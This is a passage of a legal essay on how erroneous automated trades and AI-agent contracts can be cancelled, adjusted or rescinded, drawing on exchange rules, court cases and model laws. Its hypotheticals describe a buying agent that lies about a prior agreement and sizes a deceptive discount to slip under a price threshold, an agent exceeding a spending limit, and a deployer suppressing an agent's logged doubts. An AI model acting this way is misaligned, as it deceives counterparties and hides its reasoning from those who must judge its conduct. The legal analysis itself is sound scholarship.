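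Most of the exceptions concern bands that are missing or wrong. FINRA gives the example of a company that replaces every ten of its shares with one. The old shares closed at $5, so a new one should be worth about $50. If trading nevertheless opens at $5, the system will calculate a band from $4.50 to $5.50, and every trade inside it will be about 90% below what the share should be worth. An officer can then substitute $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades that fall too far below it.

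On 24 January 2023 the bands went wrong on a much larger scale. The SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026) traces the failure to maintenance the evening before. NYSE staff meant to turn off a backup trading system but sent the shutdown commands to the main system, which was already off. Overnight the backup sent out empty quotes for 2,824 of the 3,421 shares listed on the exchange. These quotes made it look as though the morning auctions for those shares had already happened, so the main system skipped the auctions at 9:30.

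The opening auction normally sets a share's first price of the day, and the first price band depends on that price. Without auctions, the system cancelled the orders meant only for an auction and matched the rest. One company's share price swung by more than 27% within milliseconds. In 84 shares, the first trades were so far from the wider market that the bands formed around bad prices and trading soon paused. The NYSE announced at 9:48 that all its systems were operational, but its staff didn't discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

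*Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), an exchange statement reprinted by Markets Media, explains how the NYSE chose which trades to break. To qualify, a trade had to occur after 9:30 but before the exchange received the stock's first price band, and at a price further from the reference price than the band system's percentages allowed. About 4,341 trades in 251 stocks met both conditions, and the NYSE cancelled most of them the same day. A trade made a moment later at an equally bad price, but within a band based on the first bad trade, did not qualify.

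The NYSE later paid more than $5.77 million to member firms that claimed losses, some of it probably for trades that were not canceled. In March 2026 it agreed to a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The speed of the cancellations is good evidence for a published rule, since a court could not have sorted through thousands of trades in two days. But this case is a poor example of a neutral venue applying the rule, because the NYSE had caused the errors itself and then decided which of its customers' trades to undo. The outside check on its conduct took three years.

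### Adjusting the price instead of cancelling

Markets in options and futures usually keep an erroneous trade and change its price. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, often a share, at a set price. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2015), which contains a filing by the Chicago Board Options Exchange, describes adjusting the price as the industry's general policy. The main reason it gives is that options traders usually make a second trade to offset the risk of the first, so cancelling only one would leave them exposed to the risk of the other.

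The exchange first estimates a theoretical price, meaning what the option should have cost. For an option that somebody sold too cheaply, this is normally the best bid anywhere in the market just before the trade. The exchange then usually sets a new price that is slightly worse than the theoretical price for the party that made the error. For trades between professionals, it subtracts a set amount from the seller's price or adds it to the buyer's, and it multiplies that amount by up to three for the largest orders. For example, if the theoretical price is $5 and the set amount is 20 cents, a firm that sold 300 contracts at $1 by mistake would have a multiplier of 2.5 and receive $4.50. It would recover most of its loss but still bear 50 cents of it because of its mistake.

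The filing also addresses an abuse that any right to undo a deal invites. A buyer can take an option offered at a suspiciously low price, keep it if the market rises, and report an error to get the trade cancelled if the market falls. To discourage this, the rule treats a sale as erroneous only if the price was too low, and a purchase only if it was too high. Requests must also arrive quickly. A Cboe circular gave ordinary customers 30 minutes and professionals 15.

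Futures exchanges moved in the same direction. CME Group's *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* records that the company's exchanges, which include the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, shifted over several years from cancelling trades to adjusting prices, and removed the word "bust" from their rules in December 2010. In an earlier filing, CME Group said the change would help protect the party that had not made the error. Trades within a published range around the market price cannot be reviewed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Real-time market monitoring* requires US futures exchanges to have the power to adjust or cancel trades under clear, fair and public standards.

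Cancelling a trade is simpler than adjusting it because the official only has to decide that the price was badly wrong. To adjust a trade, the official must also decide what the right price was, which can take judgment. According to the Chicago filing, exchanges quoted more than 500,000 different options, compared with about 7,000 securities in the stock market, so reliable quotes are sometimes missing. Officials then estimate a price from similar options, the price of the underlying share and past trading.

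Adjustment can also leave someone with a purchase they would not have made at the new price. The 2015 filing recognised that ordinary customers might have limited funds and often treated them differently. Even so, MIAX (2022), which runs several options exchanges, announced that from July 2022 officials would adjust rather than cancel obvious errors when a customer was involved. All the other options exchanges were to make the change at the same time.

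The two sides can also settle the matter themselves. Cboe (2019) allows them to cancel or adjust an options trade on any terms that everyone involved accepts. Nikolova (2026) reports in *Cboe to launch self-service Mutual Adjust/Bust tool in Customer Web Portal* that the exchange was due to introduce an online tool in September 2026 that would let members propose and approve such changes without contacting its trading desk. Two companies' agents could send each other the same kind of request without going through an exchange. A buyer that had just gained $360,000 would have little reason to approve it, but might do so if it expected to keep dealing with the same supplier.

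### Using the rule where there is no exchange

Stocks are unusually easy to compare because one share of a company is the same as another, and the market records its price many times a day. Some of what agents buy is also easy to compare. For example, a program can estimate the going rate for a new tablet of a particular model from what other shops charge. The used snowboard in Anthropic's Project Deal had no going rate. An official could look at what similar boards had sold for, much as options officials look at similar options, but the estimate might easily be off by 30%.

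The percentages would also have to be much wider, because shops often discount goods heavily to clear old stock and FINRA's thresholds would cancel many deliberate sales. A margin of perhaps 70% or 80% would avoid most of these cancellations and still catch a price with a missing zero, but it would not help an agent that overpaid by half.

A price rule also needs somebody with authority over both sides. FINRA can enforce its decisions because a member that refuses to carry one out violates FINRA's conduct rules. Most agent purchases have no such authority because they go through a shop's ordinary web pages, where only the shop's terms and the general law apply. An online marketplace could write a price rule into the terms that buyers and sellers accept, but it earns money from sales and might favour the sellers who bring in most of its business.

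Not every trading venue wants to break mispriced trades. In November 2026 the price of bitcoin in Canadian dollars on Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, briefly fell to C$24,250, about 70% below the wider market. Kraken let the trades stand, according to *Kraken to Honor BTC/CAD Trades After 70% Price Dislocation* (Smith, 2026). The gap was larger than the one that led US stock exchanges to cancel trades after the Flash Crash.

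Even with a good reference price and a willing venue, a price rule would miss many of the errors that agents make. The hotel in the wrong Paris may have charged a normal rate, and an agent can choose an unsuitable television at any price. A price rule is useful for stale prices, misplaced decimal points and some software faults, but a marketplace could also catch those errors with a price band before either agent completed the deal.

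### The tablet sale under a price rule

Suppose the wholesaler and the buyer had traded through a marketplace that used FINRA's percentages for normal hours. With a reference price of $400, the threshold is 3%, or $12, so the marketplace would break any sale at $388 or less. The tablets sold for $40, which is 90% below the reference price, so the sale would be broken even under the 60% threshold from the Flash Crash. A price band would have blocked the sale.

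Suppose the buyer resells 600 of the 1,000 tablets for $390 each before the marketplace cancels the original sale. The buyer gets back its $40,000 but owes the wholesaler 1,000 tablets and has only 400. The resales stand because their price is within 3% of the going rate. The buyer collected $234,000 from them and would have to spend about $240,000 on replacements, so it loses about $6,000 because of somebody else's mistake, and the wholesaler recovers everything.

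The result is much harsher if the buyer passed on the low price by reselling the 600 tablets for $100 each. It would have received only $60,000 and would lose $180,000 replacing them. The marketplace could prevent this loss by breaking the resales too, since $100 is also far below $400. But it would then be taking tablets from the later customers, which is what defenders of finality fear.

Adjusting the price would avoid the search for replacements. The marketplace could cancel the sale of the 400 unsold tablets and charge the buyer another $360 for each of the 600 it had resold, or $216,000 in total. A buyer that had resold at $100 would be no better off than under a full cancellation. An options exchange would set the new price somewhat below $400, so the wholesaler would pay for part of its error.

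The outcome also depends on which deadline the marketplace chooses. If the wholesaler had 30 minutes from the sale to apply, an end-of-day review would come too late. Under FINRA's approach, the 30 minutes would begin only when the marketplace's official learned of the sale. Software that compared every sale with the reference price could flag the problem at once, perhaps before the buyer's agent had resold anything.

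In the version where the buyer's agent lies, the marketplace would reach the same result, and the wholesaler would not have to prove the lie. But a dishonest agent could read the published threshold and keep its discount within it. If it used a lie to get a price of $389, the discount would be only 2.75%, too small to break the sale, and the buyer would gain $11,000 on the order. To recover that money, the wholesaler would need a remedy based on what the buyer's agent said.

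## The case for letting courts set deals aside for mistake

Under a price rule, it doesn't matter what the parties knew or what they told each other. Courts can examine both, so they can deal with a lie that lowered a price by only 2.75%, or a mistake on an ordinary shop's website. But they are much slower than an exchange official, and their decisions are harder to predict.

Courts start from the rule that a mistake does not release anyone from a contract. They judge an agreement by what each side appeared to accept, because nobody could rely on a deal if the other side could escape it by describing its private thoughts. They make exceptions when the other side knew about the mistake, sometimes when it should have known, and when a false statement led to the deal.

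### The mispriced printers

On 8 January 2003, someone working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66 on the websites of Digilandmall, a Singapore company. The company found out five days later, when a customer asked whether the price was right. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, and the company's automated system had been confirming the orders within minutes.

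Six of the buyers sued when Digilandmall refused to deliver. Together they had ordered 1,606 printers, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a journal note on the case. At the usual price, they stood to gain about S$6 million.

The buyers' own messages and internet searches hurt their case. In an online chat at 1:25 a.m., a friend told the first buyer that the price was probably wrong. When the friend asked how many printers he wanted, the buyer answered "as many as I can!" Others looked up the normal price before ordering. One of the six buyers, a lawyer, advised another that the contract would be binding.

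The Singapore High Court held in *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004) that the contracts were void. The Singapore Court of Appeal reached the same result in 2005 but narrowed the rule. The High Court had thought constructive knowledge was enough, meaning that a reasonable person in the buyers' position would have known of the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that a contract is void only if the other party actually knew of the mistake. A court can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as actual knowledge.

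One of the six had taken almost no part. His brother woke him at about 3 a.m., and he asked his brother to order some printers without saying how many. The brother ordered 330. The court thought it reasonable to attribute the brother's knowledge to the buyer. A company that leaves its buying to an AI agent is in a somewhat similar position, although a program's knowledge is harder to establish than a person's.

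### What the other side has to know

The rule about actual knowledge long predates online shopping. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, an English case from 1939, the sellers of Argentine hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per skin. The earlier negotiations had used prices per skin, as was usual in the trade, so the buyer must have noticed the mistake. The court held that there was no contract.

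The mistake also has to concern a term of the contract, such as the price, and not just a reason for agreeing to it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus*, an English case from 2008, a company settled a shipping claim for the wrong amount because its employee had used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement still stood because the date was not one of its terms.

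Singapore's courts also have a more flexible power under equity, a body of law that English judges developed to soften rules that worked unfairly. Under this power, constructive knowledge is enough if the other party also behaved badly, for instance by deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected mistake. The contract is then voidable instead of void. Nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, but a court deciding whether to set aside a voidable one considers the interests of anyone who has since bought in good faith. It also considers how careless the mistaken party was, though carelessness alone does not rule out relief.

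English courts may lack this power. According to study notes from Oxford University Press, the English Court of Appeal in *Great Peace v Tsavliris* rejected an equitable power to undo contracts for mistake, partly because it was too uncertain. The court also called for legislation to make the remedies more flexible. *Great Peace* concerned a mistake both parties shared, and the Singapore judges declined to extend the ruling to unilateral mistakes.

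American law is more generous to the mistaken party. Under section 153 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, the mistaken party can rescind if the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. They can also rescind if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable (roughly, grossly unfair), even if the other side had no idea anything was wrong.

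California adopted the unconscionability rule in the Supreme Court of California's *Donovan v. RRL Corp* (2001). A newspaper had advertised a Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a buyer who knew nothing of the error offered the full advertised price. The Supreme Court of California held that this made a contract but that the dealer could rescind it. When the other side is innocent, the mistaken party has to show four things:

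1. The mistake concerned a basic assumption behind the contract.
2. It made the exchange materially worse for the mistaken party.
3. The mistaken party does not bear the risk of the mistake.
4. Enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

A significant price error usually satisfies the first two conditions. The dealer's error was 32% of the intended price, and the court cited earlier cases with errors as small as 6%. Ordinary carelessness does not defeat the claim unless the mistaken party failed to act in good faith and deal fairly.

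The third condition could cause trouble for businesses that use AI agents. A party bears the risk if it knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway. A wholesaler might bear the risk, for example, if it knows its price records are often out of date and still lets an agent sell from them.

The two American routes require different evidence. In February 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, considered a dispute, not involving AI, in which a company called JBNC said that the other side had known about and encouraged its mistaken beliefs. The court held that JBNC had to prove this knowledge because it had based its claim on it. The test from *Donovan* was an alternative for cases where the other side was innocent.

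### False statements

A false statement usually gives the victim an easier case than a mistake does. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* defines misrepresentation as a false and material statement that induces someone to enter a contract, and describes the resulting contract as typically voidable. The victim does not have to prove that the other side noticed the mistake, because the other side caused it.

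Courts can rescind a contract over a false statement even when the person who made it believed it was true, as the Singapore Court of Appeal mentioned in the printer case. This helps people misled by AI agents, which can make false statements that nobody at the deployer intended or knew about. The victim still has to show that the statement counts as the deployer's own, but that should not be difficult if the deployer put the agent forward to negotiate.

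If an outside data supplier lies to the wholesaler's agent about a price, and the agent sells too cheaply to an innocent buyer as a result, the buyer has not misrepresented anything. The wholesaler would have to rely on the law of mistake or pursue the supplier.

### Deals outside the agent's authority

If an agent exceeded its instructions, its deployer may argue that there was never a contract with the counterparty. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) sets out the rule for human agents. A contract binds the principal if the agent openly acted for the principal and had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority covers what the principal allowed the agent to do. Apparent authority covers what the principal's conduct led the counterparty to reasonably believe the agent was allowed to do.

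A private spending limit is therefore weak protection. If an agent exceeds a customer's $100 limit on running shoes, the customer probably has to pay, because the shop has no way to know about the limit. The customer is much better protected if the agent sends the shop a mandate that states the limit.

Human agents who do not reveal whom they represent can become parties to the contract themselves, so that the other side has somebody to sue. An AI agent has no money of its own, so this rule would not help a counterparty who could not find the deployer.

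### The missing prices in *Quoine v B2C2*

The printer buyers discussed the mistake before they ordered. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), by contrast, software made the trades around midnight, and no person on either side saw the price in advance.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it as a market maker. Its chief technical officer estimated that it did about 98% of the market making there. A program called the Quoter copied prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. B2C2, a trading firm, had its own software, which one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The trades came about as follows:

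1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update the Quoter. The program lost its outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Staff received no warning because the error notification was off.
2. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the orders that remained.
3. B2C2's software normally calculated its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. When it had too few to work with, it used a fallback price that Boonen had written into it, 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04.
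4. Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software valued their debts using the nearly empty list of orders, concluded that they might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
5. B2C2's offers were now the cheapest on the exchange. Thirteen trades went through at 9.99999 or 10 bitcoin for each ether, about 250 times the market rate.

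B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the normal price would have been about 12 bitcoin. The exchange did not check whether customers could afford these forced purchases, so it spent about 3,000 bitcoin on Pulsar's behalf although Pulsar had only about 13.5.

At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

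### Why the majority let the trades stand

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible", but Quoine relied on a statement, posted on its website a month before the trades, that it could cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract because Quoine had not told users about it. Even if it had been, the judges thought it covered only prices that the system had calculated wrongly, and they doubted that it could let Quoine cancel any trade it found unreasonable. Quoine might have avoided the case if it had set a clear price rule and given users proper notice.

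Quoine had no right to cancel, so it had to argue that its customers' mistake had made the trades void or voidable. Four of the five judges rejected the argument.

The majority first held that there was no mistake about a term. Both programs had worked as their owners intended and had produced the prices they were supposed to produce in such conditions. The customers' mistake was to believe that the exchange would work properly. The majority compared this to the mistake about the unloading date in *Statoil*.

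The majority then considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake was of the right kind after all. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. It could do only what its programmer had decided, so the judges considered what the programmer knew. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or ought to have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake.

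What the programmer knew is relevant from the time of programming until the contract is made, but not afterwards. A programmer who learns of a mistake after writing the software, and leaves it running to profit from the mistake, is in no better position than one who planned to profit from such a mistake from the start.

Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had accepted that he added the fallback mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had lowered the price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10, and did not think there was a real possibility anyone would accept it. He knew nothing about the Quoter's failure until after the trades. His email showed only what he realised the next morning, and the majority thought someone who had set a trap would hardly have reacted that way.

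The judgment discusses criticism of the trial decision by the legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, who thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know about a future mistake. They warned that if only knowledge at the time of contracting counted, any firm that traded through software would be immune from the law of mistake. The majority answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake. That test covers a programmer who deliberately sets a trap. But the programmer must also be acting to take advantage of such a mistake, so one who never thinks about extreme prices is safer than one who studies how they arise.

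### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine set the trades aside in equity. He would not have held them void, because he agreed that the customers had made no mistake about a term.

Lord Mance's test was whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have concluded that the trades resulted from a gross error. The test does not depend on whether anyone was awake when the trades were made. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and he did not think that people who use them accept every result of an obvious breakdown. Boonen's email made the case easy for him because it showed that B2C2 had recognised the problem as soon as a person looked.

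Lord Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness justified a windfall of perhaps millions of dollars. He pointed out that the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He also thought it could be unconscionable to keep money after learning that it came from an obvious mistake, even if the recipient had not caused it.

The majority considered such a test artificial. In its view, both sides had chosen to trade through software without reserving a right to review the results, so a court should not give them one. Lord Mance replied that contract law routinely asks what reasonable people would have understood, and that it was no less artificial to judge trades made in April 2017 by what Boonen was thinking when he wrote the software the year before.

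His approach is better suited to obvious errors than to ordinary bad bargains. Few traders would have doubted that a price at 250 times the market rate was a mistake, but many would disagree about one that was 30% too high. For extreme prices, his approach would often produce the same result as a published price rule, but traders wouldn't know the threshold in advance.

Lord Mance would also have protected anyone who had since bought in good faith. B2C2's software had sold just under a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody had argued that this should prevent relief.

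### What B2C2 won

The court held that Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling the trades. It also rejected the argument that B2C2 had unjustly enriched itself, because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts.

B2C2 lost on a second claim, that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. Under a trust, the coins would have belonged to B2C2 and generally been protected from Quoine's creditors. The trial judge had found a trust because Quoine kept its customers' assets separate from its own. The appeal judges disagreed because Quoine's stored coins did not have to match its customers' balances, and it had warned customers that they might lose their assets if it went bankrupt. They considered B2C2 more like a bank customer, with Quoine owing it a debt. They did not decide whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all.

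The trial judge had also refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. That left B2C2 with a claim for damages. When the appeal judgment came on 24 February 2020, almost three years after the trades, the courts had still not decided the amount.

### When nobody wrote the price

Boonen had chosen the number 10, so a court could ask him why. But no programmer chooses the price that an AI agent offers in a negotiation. The company that trained the model may know nothing about tablets, and the deployer knows what it asked the agent to do but cannot be sure what the agent will say. A court that looked for the programmer's state of mind might find that nobody had thought about the price, and under the majority's test the deal would then probably stand.

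The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for AI that might be said to have "a mind of its own". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents can no longer be accurately described as machines that simply respond to their programming, since they can already deceive people and strategically withhold information.

Unlike B2C2's software, an AI agent can also note in writing that a price looks like an error before it accepts an offer of a tablet for $40. The majority looked back to the programming because the software was not aware of anything when it traded. This reasoning is less convincing when the agent's records show that it identified the mistake and went ahead.

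One response is to treat whatever the agent detected as the deployer's knowledge, much as the court attributed one brother's knowledge to the other in the printer case. However, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a legal agency relationship requires the agent's agreement as well as the principal's, and that a language model cannot agree. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) expects courts to turn to agency law instinctively, but points out that agency law attributes acts and authority to the principal. Knowledge may therefore need a separate rule. Courts could adopt one without deciding that software is a legal agent, just as UETA treats a contract between two programs as binding without deciding that either has a mind.

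Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose work Kolt discusses, argue that the law can ascribe intentions to AI agents that have none and hold them to objective standards. This avoids the question of what the software knew. For mistakes, a court could ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have noticed, which is close to Lord Mance's test. This seems the most practical of these answers because it works even if the agent kept no useful records. It would also stop a deployer from benefiting by using an agent that is bad at spotting errors.

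Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the 'Objective' Theory of Contracts*, is more radical and sees no reason to enforce the output of language models if it is entirely disconnected from what any human intended. He adds that in many cases people could still agree in advance to accept whatever a model produced, and a court would then be enforcing the human agreement. Hoffman (2026), a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that 49 state legislatures have already decided to enforce contracts made by electronic agents, and that enforcing them settles which human is responsible. He also doubts that every real case contains such an agreement between humans. There may have been none behind the tablet sale, since nobody at the two companies had discussed it. On Toomey's view, a court might then refuse to enforce the sale even if the price had been right, which would make ordinary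 automated trade very uncertain.

Evidence is a further problem. Hoffman's *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* considers whether courts could use an agent's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. This text could serve the same purpose as the chat messages in the printer case, but it may leave out what produced the decision. A deployer that expected a lawsuit could also tell its agent not to record doubts about a price. If courts relied heavily on these records, they might mainly catch the deployers that kept honest ones.

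Some scholars would rely less on contract law. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* discusses proposals to make AI providers strictly liable for failures, as manufacturers can be for defective products, partly because users often cannot find or fix the faults. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering can control some of the risks of AI agents better than rules written for people can. Neither approach determines whether the buyer may keep the cheap tablets.

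### The tablet sale in court

In the first version, the wholesaler's agent offers tablets at $40 because nobody has updated the price records. A Singapore court would have to decide whether this was a mistake about a term. The wholesaler would compare itself to Digilandmall, whose website also displayed a price it never meant to charge. The buyer would cite *Quoine* and argue that the agent correctly offered the price in the records, so the wholesaler was mistaken only in believing the records were up to date. The wholesaler seems to have the better argument, because it was wrong about the price it was offering and not just about market conditions, but the result is uncertain.

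The court would then ask what the buyer knew. If the buyer had only told its agent to get tablets for less than $350, the wholesaler would probably have to bear its $360,000 loss under the majority's test. If the buyer had told the agent to search for pricing errors and order as many units as possible, the sale could be void. It could also be void if one of the buyer's employees had noticed the error before the agent accepted and let the purchase continue, but noticing it an hour after the agent accepted would make no difference.

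Suppose instead that, before accepting, the agent had written in its log that $40 was almost certainly a mistake. It is unclear how the majority's test would treat this note, because no person had read it. If the court attributed the agent's information to the buyer, the note would be nearly as damaging to the buyer's case as the messages about the printers.

Under Lord Mance's test, the court would ask whether a reasonable buyer who knew the usual price could have believed the 90% discount was genuine. If there was no sign of a clearance sale or a fault in the tablets, the answer is probably no, and the wholesaler could set the sale aside. The 600 resold tablets would complicate the remedy, since equity protects people who bought in good faith.

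An American court would probably be the most sympathetic to the wholesaler. A price at a tenth of the usual level gives a buyer reason to know of a mistake, and the error is far larger than the one in *Donovan*. The buyer would answer that the wholesaler knowingly took a risk with old records. It could also cite *Kemper*, an earlier California case in which the court allowed rescission for mistake only if the other party could be returned to its original position. The buyer can no longer return 600 of the tablets, although the court might be able to resolve that with a payment.

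In the second version, the buyer's agent falsely states that the wholesaler has already agreed to $40. If the wholesaler can prove what the agent said, this is a straightforward case of misrepresentation, because the false statement was material and led the selling agent to lower its price. It should not matter whether anyone at the buyer planned the lie.

The claim would also cover the smaller lie that produced a price of $389, which the price rule did not catch. But a contested lawsuit could easily cost more than the $11,000 at stake. The printer case took two years to get through the appeal court, and *Quoine* took nearly three. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Hoffman argue in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that the legal system is unprepared for agents that make contracts at machine speed. McCormack's organisation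 offers a private alternative to the courts, so it stands to gain from this argument, but few companies would spend two years in court over $11,000.

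## The case for a statutory right to correct errors

Under a well-written statute, a person who orders 1,000 of something instead of 100 could cancel by sending the seller a quick message and returning the goods. A lawsuit is a poor substitute because it can take years. The printer case and *Quoine v B2C2* each took two years or more, and almost nobody would wait that long to resolve a dispute over a television.

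The law of mistake also depends heavily on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish when two programs made the deal. Legislators can tie a statutory right to facts that are easier to prove, such as whether a website showed the customer a review page. They can also stop sellers from removing the right in their terms. *Position Paper DFA* (2025), by the Portuguese consumer organisation DECO, argues that automated contracts need specific regulation because people who deal with chatbots and virtual assistants are often unaware that they have made a contract.

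Legislators have been writing rules on correcting errors since the 1990s. Most of the older ones cover mistakes people make at a keyboard, while newer proposals also try to cover mistakes made by software.

### Section 10 of UETA

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act applies when a change or error in an electronic record occurs "in a transmission between ...", in the words of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*. Only two of the section's three rules are useful when no individual took part.

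The Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* includes a rule for companies that have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If one company followed the procedure and the other would have caught the error by following it but did not, the company that followed it can cancel the effect of the faulty record.

Suppose a restaurant chain and a food supplier agree that every order will state the number of cases and the expected total, and that the supplier's system will check that the two match. The chain's agent orders 40 cases of oil at $50 each, but a transmission fault changes 40 to 400 and leaves the expected total at $2,000. If the supplier's system skips the check and ships 400 cases, the chain can cancel the order.

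This rule works well for two AI agents because it applies no matter who or what caused the error, or what anyone knew. But the companies must have agreed beforehand on a procedure that would have caught the error. Checking the total, for example, would not reveal that the agent had ordered the wrong kind of oil. Two agents that meet once on the open web will usually have no such agreement, although a marketplace could require one from all its users.

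A separate right protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. It applies only if that agent gave the individual no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To cancel, the individual must meet three conditions, the last two of which appear in the Michigan Legislature's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record* (2000):

1. On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other side about it and explains that they did not intend the order.
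2. They take reasonable steps to return or destroy whatever they received.
3. They have not used it or gained any benefit from it.

The parties cannot contract out of this right. FPF notes that companies therefore can't avoid it with terms that make customers responsible for all errors, and instead rely on confirmation prompts, alerts and purchase limits. A shopper who accidentally orders ten kettles from a one-click shop can cancel. If the shop first showed a page saying "10 kettles", the shopper has no right to cancel under this rule and must turn to the law of mistake or the shop's returns policy.

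This right does not help when both sides use AI agents and no person deals with the other side's software. It is less clear whether the right helps a person who sends an AI agent to an automated shop. FPF reads the section as allowing people to cancel purchases their agents made if they had no opportunity to correct an error, but the statutory text is narrower. If an agent turns a clear request for two boxes of dog food into an order for 101 two-packs, the agent has made the error, and the Act's official comment leaves such system errors to the section's other rules. A user who types the wrong quantity has made an error, but while dealing with their own agent rather than the shop's.

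A court might answer that the agent belongs to the company that supplies it. It would then have to explain why a shop should lose a sale because another company's software lacked a confirmation step. An agent that buys through a shop's ordinary web pages will also usually pass through a review page, so the shop has arguably provided an opportunity to correct the order, even though no person saw the page.

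If neither of these rules applies, other law, usually the law of mistake, determines the error's effect. This fallback is available even when no individual took part, but the two companies must then argue in court about what each side knew.

### Article 14 of the UN Convention

The United Nations adopted a similar right for cross-border business deals in 2005, in its Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts. Article 14 applies when a person makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system and the system offers no opportunity to correct it. The person can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if they notify the other party as soon as possible and have not used or materially benefited from the goods or services.

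The Convention is clearer than UETA about employees, because it also lets the company a person was acting for withdraw the message. It does not cover consumer purchases. Like UETA, it only lets the mistaken party back out, so a buyer who typed 1,000 instead of 100 can't insist that the seller deliver 100. *Electronic Transactions* (2015), a national law with a parallel rule, also requires automated systems to give people a chance to correct input errors.

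Article 14 provides no remedy when no individual took part. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN commission that drafted the Convention, explains in the guide to a newer model law that the typical case is an accidental keystroke in an order on a website. An AI agent's misreading is not an input error by a person, and an instruction that a user mistypes to their own agent never goes to the other party's system, so the Convention leaves both to other law.

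### The UNCITRAL Model Law

UNCITRAL wrote its Model Law on Automated Contracting partly to fill this gap. It adopted the text in July 2024, and in December the UN General Assembly recommended that states consider it. A model law has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

Article 7 covers attribution, which means identifying the person behind an automated action. If the parties have agreed on a procedure, perhaps by accepting a marketplace's rules, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. Courts would look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A deployer cannot avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

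Attribution does not settle whether the deployer has to honour the deal. For that, UNCITRAL offers an optional provision, Article 8. Under it, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if two things are true:

- The party behind the action could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

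A court would judge what the deployer could have expected at the time of the action, considering the type of deal and usual practice in the trade. One suggestion during drafting was to treat an action as unexpected if the deployer would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms.

Stern and Greenwood's hotel booking meets the first condition, because the customer could not reasonably have expected a room in the wrong Paris. It would probably meet the second only if the reservation included the note about the Texas conference.

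The drafters also considered a general rule for finding a person's state of mind when software acts alone. Under one proposal, a court could look at how someone had designed and deployed the system, which is close to what the majority did in *Quoine*. They dropped the idea because national laws and circumstances vary so much, and left the matter to judges. Article 8 at least makes the question easier for AI agents because, like Lord Mance's test, it lets a court ask what a reasonable counterparty ought to have known, even if no person was paying attention.

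Article 8 has large gaps. It sets no deadline for complaining, does not say how to return goods or money, and does not protect people who bought the goods later. The parties can also agree to exclude it, so a powerful seller could do so in its terms. UETA does not let the parties exclude the individual's right.

### The European Law Institute's proposals

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars that drafts model rules, has gone further for consumers. In May 2025 it published rules on "digital assistants", its name for software that makes contracts for consumers. Its *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) summarises the main rules. Article 6 requires the supplier to let consumers either confirm or object to contracts, or opt out entirely. Other articles deal with suppliers' conflicts of interest and require suppliers to warn users about trading partners they know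 to be problematic.

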